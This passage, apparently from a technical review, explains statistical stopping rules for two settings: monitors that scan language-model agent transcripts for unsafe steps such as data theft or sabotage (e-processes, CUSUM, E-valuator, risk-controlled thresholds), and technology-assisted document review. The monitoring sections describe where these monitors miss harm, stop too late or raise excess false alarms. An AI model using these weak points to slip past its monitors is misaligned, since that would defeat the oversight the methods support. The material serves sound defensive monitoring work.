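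Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching $100. If the chance of getting there with a safe transcript were more than 1%, this plan would bring in more than $1 on average, which is impossible, so the chance is at most 1%. More generally, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α on a safe transcript is at most α. This is Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises the alarm at 1/α can therefore check after every step of a transcript of any length and keep its false alarm rate within α.

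The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process. A safe step has a 0.02 probability of being flagged, which multiplies the ratio by 10, and otherwise multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.98, so the average multiplier is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as the average multiplier is at most 1 given everything that came before. At α = 1% the threshold is 100, which the ratio reaches exactly if the first two steps are both flagged.

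Polson and colleagues estimate that detection takes roughly log(1/α) divided by the average gain in the log of the ratio per unsafe step. In the example, this is about 15 steps, or slightly more in practice because the ratio usually overshoots the threshold. They also simulated a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, tested against a fair coin with a threshold of 100. The formula gave 100.8 tosses, and the simulated average was 103.5. Making the limit on false alarms stricter by lowering α from 1% to 0.1% would add only about eight steps in the example.

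The average of two e-processes is an e-process, but the higher of the two is not. Polson and colleagues illustrate this with one gambler who bets everything on heads and another who bets everything on tails. After one toss of a fair coin, one of them is certain to have $2. An organisation with one monitor for data theft and another for sabotage can therefore raise the alarm when the average of their e-processes reaches 100 or when either reaches 200, but not when either reaches only 100.

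Averaging also helps with harm that begins late. For a transcript of 200 steps, the gambler can divide the $1 into 200 equal stakes and start betting a new one at each step. The total reaches $100 if any single stake grows 20,000-fold, so a CUSUM threshold of log 20,000, or about 9.9, keeps the false alarm rate over 200 steps at or below 1%. If the harm began at step 100, CUSUM would detect it after about 33 more steps, half as many as the likelihood ratio would need. The likelihood ratio would be faster for harm that began at step one, taking about 15 steps.

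Su and colleagues also let a monitor stop without an alarm when the e-process falls below a chosen level, such as 0.1. This saves reading and cannot add false alarms, but like Wald's lower boundary, it can miss harm that begins late. In their experiments, only the e-process tests stayed within their false alarm limit under repeated checking. Some of the standard tests detected more watermarks at a given length, so protecting against repeated checking can reduce sensitivity somewhat.

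### E-valuator

To calculate a likelihood ratio, a monitor has to know how its evidence behaves in good and bad runs. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate this from labelled past runs. In E-valuator, the evidence after step t is the density ratio of the scores from the second model, which they call the verifier:

M_t = p(scores so far, if the run fails) / p(scores so far, if the run succeeds)

This is Wald's ratio applied to the whole history of scores, so the scores can depend on one another. Sadhuka and colleagues do not model the two probabilities directly. For each step, they train a simple classifier to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If g_t is the predicted chance of success and π is the share of past runs that succeeded, then

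M_t ≈ (1 − g_t) / g_t × π / (1 − π)

For example, if 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier estimates a 20% chance that the current run will succeed, M_t is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

The 1/α threshold is reliable only for an exact e-process, and M_t is an estimate. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using labelled runs held out from the classifier's training. They record the highest value M_t reaches in each successful run, then choose a threshold that, with a stated confidence, at most a share α of future successful runs will exceed. If there are too few successful runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. With their settings, an overall limit of 1% requires at least 765 successful runs for this step alone.

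Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on six datasets of maths problems and general or medical questions. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, when the limit on false alarms was 40%. They call sensitivity "power".

| Method | False alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio with a randomised 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
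| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The first two methods exceeded the 40% limit on false alarms. E-valuator flagged more than twice as many failing runs as the calibrated threshold, but their false alarm rates were not equal, and the calibrated threshold's was only 12%. That rate may have been so low because the verifier in this test wrote its probability as text. If it used only a few distinct values, many runs would have tied, and the next threshold that flagged more runs might have exceeded the limit. The limit is also very loose, since it would allow about 400,000 false alarms on the company's million transcripts.

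Better-calibrated scores would not have solved the problem. Sadhuka and colleagues describe a verifier that assigns 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and both estimates are accurate. A monitor that flagged every run with less than a 1% chance of success would flag about half of all the successful runs.

On MATH, a dataset of math problems, E-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to stop a failing run at a 30% limit, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Stopping early can save computation, but it also ends some runs that would have succeeded. In one comparison, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The other methods based on the verifier's score needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

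### Thresholds set by risk control

Schirmer and colleagues do without accumulated evidence. They choose the threshold λ, below which a single safety score raises the alarm, by risk control, which uses labelled data to keep an error rate within a limit. Their basic version picks the highest λ for which

n / (n + 1) × R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of safe transcripts in the calibration set, R(λ) is the share of them that would raise an alarm at any step, and ε is the limit on false alarms. Because R(λ) counts whole transcripts, it already includes every chance a long transcript has to raise a false alarm. The rule therefore accounts for repeated checking, as long as new transcripts resemble the calibration ones, including in length.

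If k of the n safe transcripts raise an alarm, the left-hand side is (k + 1) / (n + 1). The added 1s count the next transcript as if it were a false alarm. A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 safe transcripts, even if none of them raises an alarm. With fewer, no threshold that could ever raise an alarm meets the condition. With 1,000 safe transcripts, up to nine may raise an alarm.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 safe transcripts, the resulting threshold has about a 37% chance of an actual false alarm rate above 1%, and about a 5% chance of one above 3%. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, a 1% limit requires at least 299 safe transcripts with no alarms.

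The same method can limit misses, but the calibration transcripts must be unsafe ones. A 5% limit requires at least 19 of them. At the company's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 190,000 random transcripts to find that many. Schirmer and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no earlier monitoring tool for language models guarantees a limit on misses. Sadhuka and colleagues say that a user of E-valuator could set such a limit by swapping the two hypotheses, though they do not test this. *Learn then Bet* claims to limit both kinds of error.

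### What the experiments found

Schirmer and colleagues compared their two thresholds with two versions of E-valuator, one with a threshold of 1/α and one with a calibrated threshold. Their first test used Claude Haiku 4.5's and Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems. Haiku solves 90% of the problems and Mistral solves 26%. Each monitor received the same scores from a model trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning.

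Only the 1/α version of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit, and only on Mistral's solutions at limits of 5% and 10%. It was also the most sensitive monitor at low limits, partly because it raised more false alarms than the limit allowed. The calibrated version of E-valuator and the stricter of the two simple thresholds had similar sensitivity, and the basic threshold was more sensitive than the stricter one. The simple thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, while E-valuator raised it much later.

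The second test used FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with a harm label on every token. The scores came from a small model trained on part of the same dataset. The simple thresholds caught the most harmful responses, missing very few. The test was favourable, since few organisations will have a scorer trained on examples so similar to the material they monitor.

The third test used the conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. The scores came from Llama Guard, which was not trained for this task. Sensitivity stayed below 80%, and the calibrated version of E-valuator did best. All the monitors kept within their false alarm limits in the second and third tests.

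A monitor can save money by using a signal that the language model already produces. For Mistral's MATH solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the outside model's scores with the lowest probability Mistral gave to any token in each step. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%, not far above the 30% that random alarms would catch at that rate. Every monitor they tested got worse, so a more elaborate stopping rule did not make up for the weaker signal.

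### Measuring detection delay

Schirmer and colleagues define detection delay as the share of a bad item that the model has produced when the alarm sounds, averaged over the bad items that the monitor catches. Leaving out the missed items can make a monitor that catches more look slower. Suppose two monitors screen the same 100 unsafe transcripts, each with 20 steps. The first catches 50 of them at step 5, so its delay is 25%. The second catches the same 50 at step 5 and 40 more at step 15, so its delay is 47%. Counting each missed transcript as a delay of 100% would raise the first monitor's delay to 62.5% and the second's to 52.5%.

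E-valuator's longer delay on MATH may partly reflect this, since Schirmer and colleagues note that E-valuator detected more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds did. They do not report how the delays compare on the solutions that every monitor caught, which would show whether the extra detections explain the difference.

Delay measured from the start of the transcript is also a poor measure of how much harm the monitor prevents. An alarm at step 100 of a 200-step transcript is very good if the harm begins at step 98 and very bad if it begins at step 5. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* treats monitoring as detecting a shift away from normal behaviour, so the natural measure is the number of steps between the shift and the alarm. To measure this, someone has to label where the harm begins.

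Such labels are hard to produce. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests how promptly a monitor intervenes on 813 unsafe responses, but its dataset marks the sentence in which harm begins, not the exact token. Agents' transcripts are even harder to label. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites earlier work on finding the cause of a failure afterwards, whose method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

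### When a simple threshold is enough

Sadhuka and colleagues found that a calibrated threshold did much worse than E-valuator, whereas Schirmer and colleagues found that simple thresholds were about as sensitive as E-valuator and raised alarms earlier. Each group was testing its own method, but the quality of the scores may explain part of the disagreement. The verifiers used by Sadhuka and colleagues ranked a successful run above a failing one 59% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When scores are this weak, one low score is weak evidence of failure, and a pattern over several steps can add a lot. Two results from Schirmer and colleagues fit this explanation, since the simple thresholds were the most sensitive with the well-trained scorer on FineHarm and E-valuator was the most sensitive with Llama Guard. Their test with the cheaper signal counts against it, because sensitivity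 fell to about 50% for both methods.

E-valuator may also gain from a separate classifier for each step. A verifier might typically give low scores early, when an agent has done little, and higher ones later. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold ignores such patterns and suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

A simple threshold therefore makes sense when a single step can reveal the problem, such as a harmful instruction in a chatbot's answer, and the organisation has a scorer suited to the task. The threshold needs a few hundred safe transcripts for calibration and no further training. Its alarms are also easier to explain to the people who receive them, because a particular step triggers each one.

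Accumulating evidence across steps is worth the extra work when each step is only slightly suspicious. With the detector that flags 2% of safe steps, a monitor that raised the alarm at the first flag would raise a false alarm on 98% of safe transcripts with 200 steps. No threshold on a single step could fix this, because the detector gives only a yes or no, but two flags in a row or five within twenty steps are informative. Accumulating evidence also suits streams with no natural end, which provide no complete transcripts for calibrating a simple threshold. E-valuator's density ratio covers the whole history, so a long run of good scores can outweigh a few bad ones. If harm may begin late, the monitor should therefore use CUSUM or spread its stakes over possible starting points.

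An organisation should test whichever rule it chooses at the false alarm rate it can tolerate. Gao cites PrefixGuard, a monitor tested on four sets of agent tasks, as evidence that a monitor can rank well without producing useful first alarms when the false alarm limit is low. *SafetyDrift* reports that its monitor detects 94.7% of violations and predicts them 3.7 steps ahead on average, but its false alarm rate is 11.8%. On the company's million transcripts, that would mean about 118,000 false alarms for 95 true ones. Even the 5% limit at which Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitors would allow about 50,000 false alarms.

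## Stopping partway through a ranked pool of documents

A monitor reading a transcript as a model writes it has to take the steps in order, but a reviewer with a complete collection can choose what to read first, for example by using technology-assisted review (TAR). In each round of TAR, people label the few hundred documents ranked most likely to be relevant, and a classifier uses the labels to rerank the rest. In a one-phase review, the rounds continue until someone decides to stop. In a two-phase review, training ends earlier and a second, often cheaper team reads everything ranked above a cutoff. The rules below are mainly for one-phase reviews.

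Reviewers usually aim for a recall target, such as finding 80% of the relevant documents, but recall depends on how many relevant documents the collection contains, which nobody knows. Suppose reviewers have read 100,000 documents from a collection of 1,000,000 and found 2,100 relevant ones. Recall is 91% if the collection contains 2,300 relevant documents, but only 50% if it contains 4,200.

Continuing a review for too long is also a failure. Relevant documents tend to become sparser as a review proceeds, so each extra point of recall requires reading more documents than the last. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, add that a litigant who must hand over 80% of the relevant documents may not want to hand over 90%.

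### Stopping when relevant documents become scarce

The simplest rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant documents. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam cite a team that stopped after 50 in a row. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant and they come in random order, the chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant is 0.99^50, or about 60%. In the example, that 1% would be 9,000 relevant documents, so the reviewers could easily stop with a recall of 19%.

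Each document reviewers read also gives them another chance to see such a run. Even if 5% of the documents were relevant, they would read only about 240 on average before reaching 50 irrelevant ones in a row. The rule takes almost no effort to apply, but it depends on the ranking having left very few relevant documents further down, and it offers no guarantee. A classifier that was not trained on a certain kind of relevant document may rank all documents of that kind below a long stretch of irrelevant ones.

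A steadier version looks at whole batches. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes an industry convention of stopping when a batch of 200 contains 20 or fewer relevant documents. At that point, reviewers are reading at least ten documents to find each relevant one, which may be more effort than the find is worth. This reason for stopping has no particular connection with recall. A collection with many borderline documents could reach the same yield at 40% recall or at 95%.

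Knee detection compares the recent yield with the earlier yield. The reviewer plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read, which gives a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. The knee is the point where the curve bends most, measured as the greatest distance from a straight line between the start and the current position. If the knee is at document i, the reviewer has now read s documents, and R_i and R_s are the numbers of relevant documents found by each point, the slope ratio is:

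ρ = (R_i / i) / ((R_s − R_i + 1) / (s − i))

Suppose the first 1,000 documents contained 500 relevant ones and the next 1,000 contained 20. The slopes are 0.5 and 0.021, so the ratio is about 24. Cormack and Grossman's rule stops the review once the reviewer has read at least 1,000 documents and the ratio has reached a threshold. The threshold is 156 minus the number of relevant documents found, or 6 if 150 or more have been found. The reviewer in this example has found 520, so the threshold is 6 and the review stops. If the reviewer had found 50, the ratio would need to reach 106.

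A stricter threshold is sensible when few relevant documents have been found, because the curve is then unreliable. Knee detection needs no extra labels, but it assumes that a sharp fall in yield means few relevant documents remain. Cormack and Grossman designed it for a recall of about 70%, and it has no setting for any other target.

### Stopping rules with a guarantee

Cormack and Grossman's target method comes with a guarantee. Reviewers first read documents at random until they find ten relevant ones, called the target set. They hide these from the classifier, then review documents in ranked order until they find all ten again.

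If the review stopped before reaching 70% recall, all ten targets would have to be among the first 70% of relevant documents that the reviewers found. The targets were chosen at random, so the chance of this is at most about 0.7^10, or 0.03. The reviewers can therefore be more than 95% confident that recall is at least 70%. This works for any ranking because it relies only on the targets being random.

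Lewis and colleagues show that, at 95% confidence, nine target documents are enough for 70% recall and ten give slightly over 74%. For other recall levels, reviewers need enough targets that the desired recall, raised to the power of the number of targets, is 0.05 or less. That means 14 targets for 80% recall and 29 for 90%. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam derive a slightly more cautious approximation, which gives 15 and 30.

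The random reading takes many reads when relevant documents are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, finding ten takes about 1,000 reads. For the company with 100 bad transcripts in 1,000,000, it takes about 100,000 reads. At $50 each, these would cost the company $5 million before the ranked review began, ten times the cost of checking every transcript its monitor flagged.

The target method also tends to make reviewers read more than they need to. On average, they have found 10/11 of the relevant documents by the time they reach the last of ten random targets, so a rule meant to secure 70% recall typically reaches about 91%. If a reviewer fails to recognise one target when it comes up, the review may continue to the end of the collection.

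Even with a larger sample, reviewers who stop once they have found the target share of it will often stop too early. With 50 relevant documents in the sample and a recall target of 80%, they would stop at the 40th. That document may come early by luck, and they would fall short of 80% recall about 58% of the time. Lewis and colleagues also prove that checking a sample repeatedly and stopping the first time it meets the target biases recall downwards. In their simplest case, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, average recall at stopping is about 45%.

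Their solution, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB), fixes a later stopping point in advance. If the sample contains r relevant documents, the recall target is t and the permitted chance of falling short is α, the review stops when reviewers find the jth of those documents, where j is the smallest number for which

P(X ≥ j) ≤ α, with X binomial (r trials, each with probability t)

X is the number of sample documents that fall within the first t of all the relevant documents. With 50 in the sample, a target of 80% and α at 5%, j is 45. Reviewers would fall short of the target only if at least 45 of the 50 fell within the first 80% of the relevant documents, which has a probability of 4.8%. How often they check doesn't matter, because they are waiting for one event they chose beforehand. The target method is the special case where j equals r.

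The table shows the benefit of a larger sample for a target of 80% recall with 95% confidence. Average recall at stopping is j / (r + 1) when the collection has many relevant documents.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Stop after finding | Average recall at stopping | Random reads at 1% prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 21 | 21 | 95% | 2,100 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 2,200 |
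| 50 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

A sample of 21 is worse than one of 14, because reviewers read more documents at random and then still have to find every document in the sample. With a sample of 22, they can leave one unfound.

Lewis and colleagues argue that a larger sample usually reduces the total number of documents that must be read, because it prevents very late stops. They tested this on nine topics from RCV1, a collection of Reuters news articles, drawing 100 random samples of each size. On one topic of medium difficulty, the worst case with 14 relevant documents in the sample required reading 14 times as many documents as the worst case with 30. On a harder topic, the worst case with 14 required reading about 152,000 documents, including the sample, in a collection of about 161,000.

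The exception was a topic on Algeria, where only 0.24% of documents were relevant. Reviewers had to read about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one in the sample, while the ranking was so good that they could find every relevant document by reading 6,400. The smallest sample therefore required the least reading overall. The company's bad transcripts are about 24 times as rare, so it would need an even stronger reason to enlarge its sample.

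Lewis and colleagues see serious flaws in a stopping rule they call the countdown method. Reviewers estimate the total number of relevant documents from a random sample at the start, then stop once they have found the desired share of that estimate. If the sample suggests 1,000 relevant documents but there are only 600, reviewers aiming for 70% recall will keep looking for a 700th that does not exist.

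### Estimating what remains

Quant, a rule proposed in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, avoids a random sample by using the classifier's own probabilities. If 1,000 unread documents each have a 2% chance of being relevant, they should contain about 20 relevant ones. Quant adds up the probabilities across the collection and estimates recall as:

estimated recall = sum of probabilities for documents already read / sum of probabilities for all documents

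The numerator uses the classifier's probabilities even though reviewers know exactly how many of the documents they have read are relevant. If the probabilities are all too high or all too low, using them in both the numerator and the denominator cancels part of the error, and this version worked substantially better in practice.

Quant stops when the estimate reaches the target, while QuantCI stops only when the lower end of an approximate 95% confidence interval reaches it. Suppose the probabilities add up to 800 for the documents already read and 200 for the rest. The estimate is 80%, so Quant would stop at an 80% target. With plausible values for the uncertainty, the interval might run from 77% to 83%, so QuantCI would not stop yet.

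Neither rule offers a real guarantee. The interval assumes that documents are independent and the classifier's probabilities well calibrated, so it accounts for chance but not for errors in those probabilities. In the tests, the classifier overestimated how many relevant documents remained on easy topics, so Quant stopped too late, and underestimated the number on hard topics, so Quant stopped too early. Such errors matter more when problems are rare. If a monitor overestimates the risk by only 0.0004 per transcript, its estimate for 990,000 unread transcripts will be almost 400 bad ones too high, which is four times the number in the company's whole collection.

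Hypergeometric tests use random sampling again, but only of the unread documents. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of drawing a certain number of relevant documents from a finite pool without putting any back. In the example, a recall below 70% would mean that more than 900 relevant documents remained among the 900,000 unread. A random sample of 3,000 would then have only about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If reviewers draw 3,000 and find nothing relevant, they can reject a recall below 70% with 95% confidence. To reach the same conclusion with one relevant document in the sample, they would need to draw about 4,700.

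Callaghan and Müller-Hansen built a stopping rule on this test. Reviewers follow the ranking until a heuristic suggests stopping, then read the remaining documents at random until the test confirms that the target has been met. Strictly, the 95% figure applies only if the sample size is fixed beforehand, because testing after every document gives the review extra chances to pass.

The heuristic part of their rule saves work by treating the most recently read documents as if reviewers had drawn them at random. If the ranking is effective, these documents are more likely to be relevant than the ones below them, so the heuristic overestimates how many relevant documents remain and stops too late. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* found that, with a recall target of 10%, the heuristic stopped at an average recall of 76%. If the classifier fails to recognize some relevant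 documents, the heuristic can instead underestimate what remains and stop too early.

Point-process models describe how relevant documents become rarer down the ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam fit a declining curve to the rate of relevant documents among those already read and extend it to the rest. The area under the extended curve is the expected number of relevant documents still to come, and a Poisson distribution with that mean gives a cautious upper estimate. The estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape. If one document in 20 is relevant throughout, ranks 10 to 100 should contain 4.5 relevant documents. If the probability of relevance is instead one over the square of the rank, they should contain only 0.09.

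Suppose reviewers have found 180 relevant documents and the upper estimate for the remainder is 15. The estimated total is 195, and 90% of that is about 176, so a review with a 90% target can stop. The method needs no random sample, but its stopping test does not apply until reviewers have read the top 2.5% of the collection, which would be 25,000 transcripts for the company.

The method's confidence setting is not a guarantee either. On 30 medical reviews with a 90% recall target, lowering the setting from 80% to 20% reduced the share of reviews that met the target only from 90% to 87%. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam therefore warn against reading the setting as the probability of meeting the target.

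### How the rules compare

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam tested several rules on the same rankings of three kinds of material. CLEF 2017 is a set of medical reviews, TREC Total Recall contains about 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, and TREC Legal contains emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. The table gives the results for a 90% recall target. "Met" is the share of topics on which the review reached the target, and "read" is the average share of the collection that reviewers read. The two point-process rows use different curves.

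| Rule | CLEF 2017 (30 topics): met | Read | TREC Total Recall (34 topics): met | Read | TREC Legal (2 topics): met | Read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect stopping | 100% | 6.1% | 100% | 0.5% | 2 of 2 | 4.0% |
| Target method, adapted to 90% | 100% | 73.6% | 97% | 21.6% | 2 of 2 | 22.3% |
| QBCB | 93% | 64.1% | 97% | 11.5% | 2 of 2 | 12.9% |
| Point process, hyperbolic | 90% | 14.7% | 100% | 3.5% | 1 of 2 | 3.8% |
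| Point process, power law | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 5.9% | 2 of 2 | 42.5% |

The rules with a guarantee were reliable but required screening many documents, especially on the medical reviews. QBCB's figures understate the screening because they leave out sampled documents that lie beyond the stopping point. Both methods screen so much because the target method must find all 30 relevant documents in its sample, and QBCB must find 49 of 50, including any that the classifier ranked near the bottom. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam instead attribute the amount of screening to an assumption that relevant documents are equally common throughout the ranking, but neither method assumes this. Six of the 30 medical topics have ten or fewer relevant documents, so a sample of 30 is impossible for them.

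The knee rule doesn't use a target, so it doesn't fit in the table. On average, screening with this rule found 99.8% of the relevant documents in the medical reviews after reading 29% of the collection, and 96% of those in the Bush emails after reading 1.6%.

Point processes did well with a fraction of the reviewing effort that the guaranteed rules required, but these were strong rankings. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam also applied them to 29 rankings of widely varying quality submitted by CLEF 2017 participants. With the hyperbolic curve, reviews met a 90% target only 35% of the time. With the power law, they met it 84% of the time, but reviewers had to read 69% of the documents, compared with 47% for perfect stopping. An organisation that doesn't know how good its ranking is should therefore be wary of the hyperbolic curve, even though it requires less reading.

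In *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023) reduced the reading that the power law requires. They trained a classifier on the labels so far to predict which unread documents are relevant, then used those predictions to fit the curve to the whole ranking instead of only the top. At a 90% target, this cut the reading from 28.1% to 15.3% on CLEF 2017 and from 42.5% to 8.8% on TREC Legal, with every target still met. On RCV1, the reading fell from 19.3% to 3.8%, and the method met the target on 43 of 45 topics.

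The result depends on training the classifier to allow for the imbalance between relevant and irrelevant documents. Without that adjustment, a classifier can learn to label almost everything irrelevant, and the review then stops too early because no relevant documents seem to remain. The two TREC Legal reviews run without it stopped after 2.5% of the documents, with an average recall of 79%, and both missed the 90% target.

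The tests of Quant and QuantCI used the same 45 RCV1 topics, with ten different starting documents for each topic. In the next table, cost is a multiple of the lowest possible cost, and the typical error is the root-mean-square gap between target and achieved recall.

| Rule | Cost at 70% target | Typical error at 70% target | Cost at 90% target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knee | 2.4 | 18 points | 2.4 |
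| QuantCI | 2.4 | 21 points | 3.4 |
| Quant | 2.9 | 27 points | 2.8 |
| Low-yield batch, with three more rounds | 5.2 | 35 points | 3.6 |
| Hypergeometric heuristic | 12.3 | 25 points | 17.3 |
| Low-yield batch, stopping at once | 13.7 | 50 points | 10.3 |

Stopping at the first poor batch gave some of the highest reading totals, because the measure penalizes stopping early by adding the further reading needed to reach the target. Even this penalty is lenient, since in practice the shortfall may go unnoticed and the further reading may never happen. QuantCI's main advantage over the knee rule was at low targets. When reviewers wanted only 10% of the relevant documents, QuantCI required 6 times the minimum reading and the knee rule 21.5 times.

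None of these rules hits a recall target very precisely. An average error of about 20 points may be tolerable for a researcher who wants most of the literature, but it is a poor basis for telling someone else that a review has found 70% of the relevant documents. In one RCV1 example, *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* found that stopping on a random sample was much more accurate. The topic's prevalence was 0.21%, so finding 50 relevant documents at random meant reading about 23,400. Using the sample therefore usually required more reading overall than the heuristics, though at a 90% target it required about the same amount or less.

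### Testing the unread documents

Whichever rule ends the review, reviewers can check the result with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the unread documents. Elusion is the share of unread documents that are relevant, so a low figure is good.

In the example, the reviewers have found 2,100 relevant documents and left 900,000 unread. They sample 3,000 of the unread documents and find three relevant ones, so elusion is 0.1%. At that rate, they have missed about 900 relevant documents, and estimated recall is 2,100 / (2,100 + 900), or 70%. With only three hits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 190 missed documents to about 2,600, which puts recall between roughly 44% and 92%. A sample of 30,000 with 30 hits would narrow the recall range to between 62% and 78%, but the reviewers would have to read ten times as many sampled documents.

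When relevant documents are rare, elusion is low even before anyone has read anything, so reviewers who report it alone can mislead people. If the reviewers had found only 210 relevant documents, the same elusion of 0.1% would mean a recall of about 19%.

Early legal reviews often used samples of 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* attributes that size to a wish to estimate elusion within two percentage points. In the example, two percent of 900,000 documents is 18,000, more than eight times the number the reviewers had found. A sample of 2,399 with no relevant documents gives a tighter bound than that margin, but it would still be consistent with about 1,100 missed documents and a recall of 65%.

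Repeating the test also raises the chance of passing by luck. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which reviewers stop, sample the unread documents and accept the result if the sample is clean. If it isn't, they add the sample to the training data, read some more and test again. Suppose recall is just below 70% and a sample of 3,000 documents has a 5% chance of being clean. If the reviewers make five attempts without improving recall much, the chance that at least one sample is clean is about 23%.

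They could plan for five tests and allow each a 1% chance of a false pass, which would take about 4,600 clean documents per test. Or they could use other evidence to decide when to stop, and draw one final sample only to report the result. Lewis and colleagues see no bias in a sample used only for reporting.

The test also depends on how well people judge the sample. If they recognise only 80% of the relevant documents in it, three hits mean the sample contains nearly four, and the estimated recall in the example falls from 70% to about 65%. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam acknowledge that work on stopping rules generally assumes consistent human judgments, even though researchers have long known that people disagree about relevance. Disagreement matters most in a small sample, where one changed label can move the estimate by several points.

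### Stopping when the medical estimate is settled

Recall may be the wrong target when a review is meant to answer a question. For example, a few large studies can establish how accurate a diagnostic test is, and finding ten more small ones may not change that conclusion. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping when the answer is clear, regardless of recall. Unlike their decision-theoretic rule, this approach does not assign penalties to reading or mistakes.

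Their better method, Confidence Boundary, works through a ranked pool and updates a combined estimate of the test's accuracy after each relevant study. Reviewers choose a threshold beforehand, such as a sensitivity of 75%, and stop when the whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. An interval from 78% to 90% would end the review, but one from 70% to 88% would not, because it includes 75%. If the true value is close to the threshold, reviewers may read the whole pool without reaching an answer.

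A simpler method, Harmonic Shrinkage, stops when every estimate so far is on the same side of the threshold by a margin that shrinks as studies accumulate. It does not use the interval. With the settings in the experiment, a first study with an estimated sensitivity of 82% would be enough to stop, however few patients it included.

Fletcher and Stevenson tested both on 135 outcomes from published medical reviews, each with at least five usable studies. They compared the decision at stopping with the decision all the studies would support. The table shows the results for sensitivity. The SCAL method estimates the number of relevant documents by sampling more thinly further down the ranking.

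| Rule | Same decision as full evidence | Documents left unread | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence Boundary | 92.6% | 74.1% | 41.5% |
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 80.7% | 93.3% | 17.5% |
| Knee, set to stop early | 98.1% | 74.7% | 90.9% |
| SCAL, set to stop early | 100% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| Target method, five documents | 99.7% | 33.2% | 99.9% |

Confidence Boundary reached the right decision in most cases with under half of the relevant studies, which supports the idea that high recall is often unnecessary. But the early-stopping knee rule left just as many documents unread, agreed with the full evidence more often and found 91% of the studies. Confidence Boundary had a clearer advantage when the question was the test's false positive rate. It left 85.3% of the documents unread, compared with 74.7% for the knee rule, although its decisions agreed with the full evidence less often (97.0%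 of cases, compared with 99.3%).

Confidence Boundary is better than the knee rule at detecting when a question has no clear answer. Fletcher and Stevenson counted stopping early as appropriate if the full evidence was conclusive, and reading to the end as appropriate if it was not. On sensitivity, Confidence Boundary acted appropriately for 80% of outcomes and the knee rule for 58.5%, because the knee rule ignores the studies' findings.

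Checking the interval after every study makes the review more likely to stop by chance, just as repeated checks do in an elusion test. Confidence Boundary stopped early on about 105 of the 135 outcomes and disagreed with the full evidence on about ten of them. Having few studies may also have contributed to these errors, because the interval assumes a roughly normal distribution, which a handful of studies may not follow. A stricter interval would probably reduce the errors but require more reading.

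The approach suits questions about an average, where each unread study is another measurement of the same quantity. It would not help a litigant who must give the other side a certain share of all the relevant documents, or a company looking for every transcript in which an agent stole data.

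## How many clean samples are enough

A company that cannot read every transcript may instead try to show that bad transcripts are rare. Suppose its reviewers read n randomly chosen transcripts and find no bad ones. They can rule out a rate of p or more only if n is large enough that finding none would be unlikely at that rate.

A random transcript is bad with probability p, and a reader recognises a bad one with probability Se, the reader's sensitivity. Each reading therefore turns up a problem with probability p × Se, and n independent readings all come back clean with probability (1 − p × Se)^n. If the reviewers accept a probability α of being misled in this way, the sample they need is

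n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p × Se)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), n is close to 3 / (p × Se) when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the number of clean transcripts that reviewers need at this confidence level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Perfect reader | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
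| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 | 59,914 |

The first row matches Mohl and colleagues' figures of about 75 for people and 120 for scanners. Their appendix also gives 199 for a scanner and 99 for a perfect reader at a rate of 2.5%, but the formula gives 239 and 119 at that rate, and 199 and 99 at 3%.

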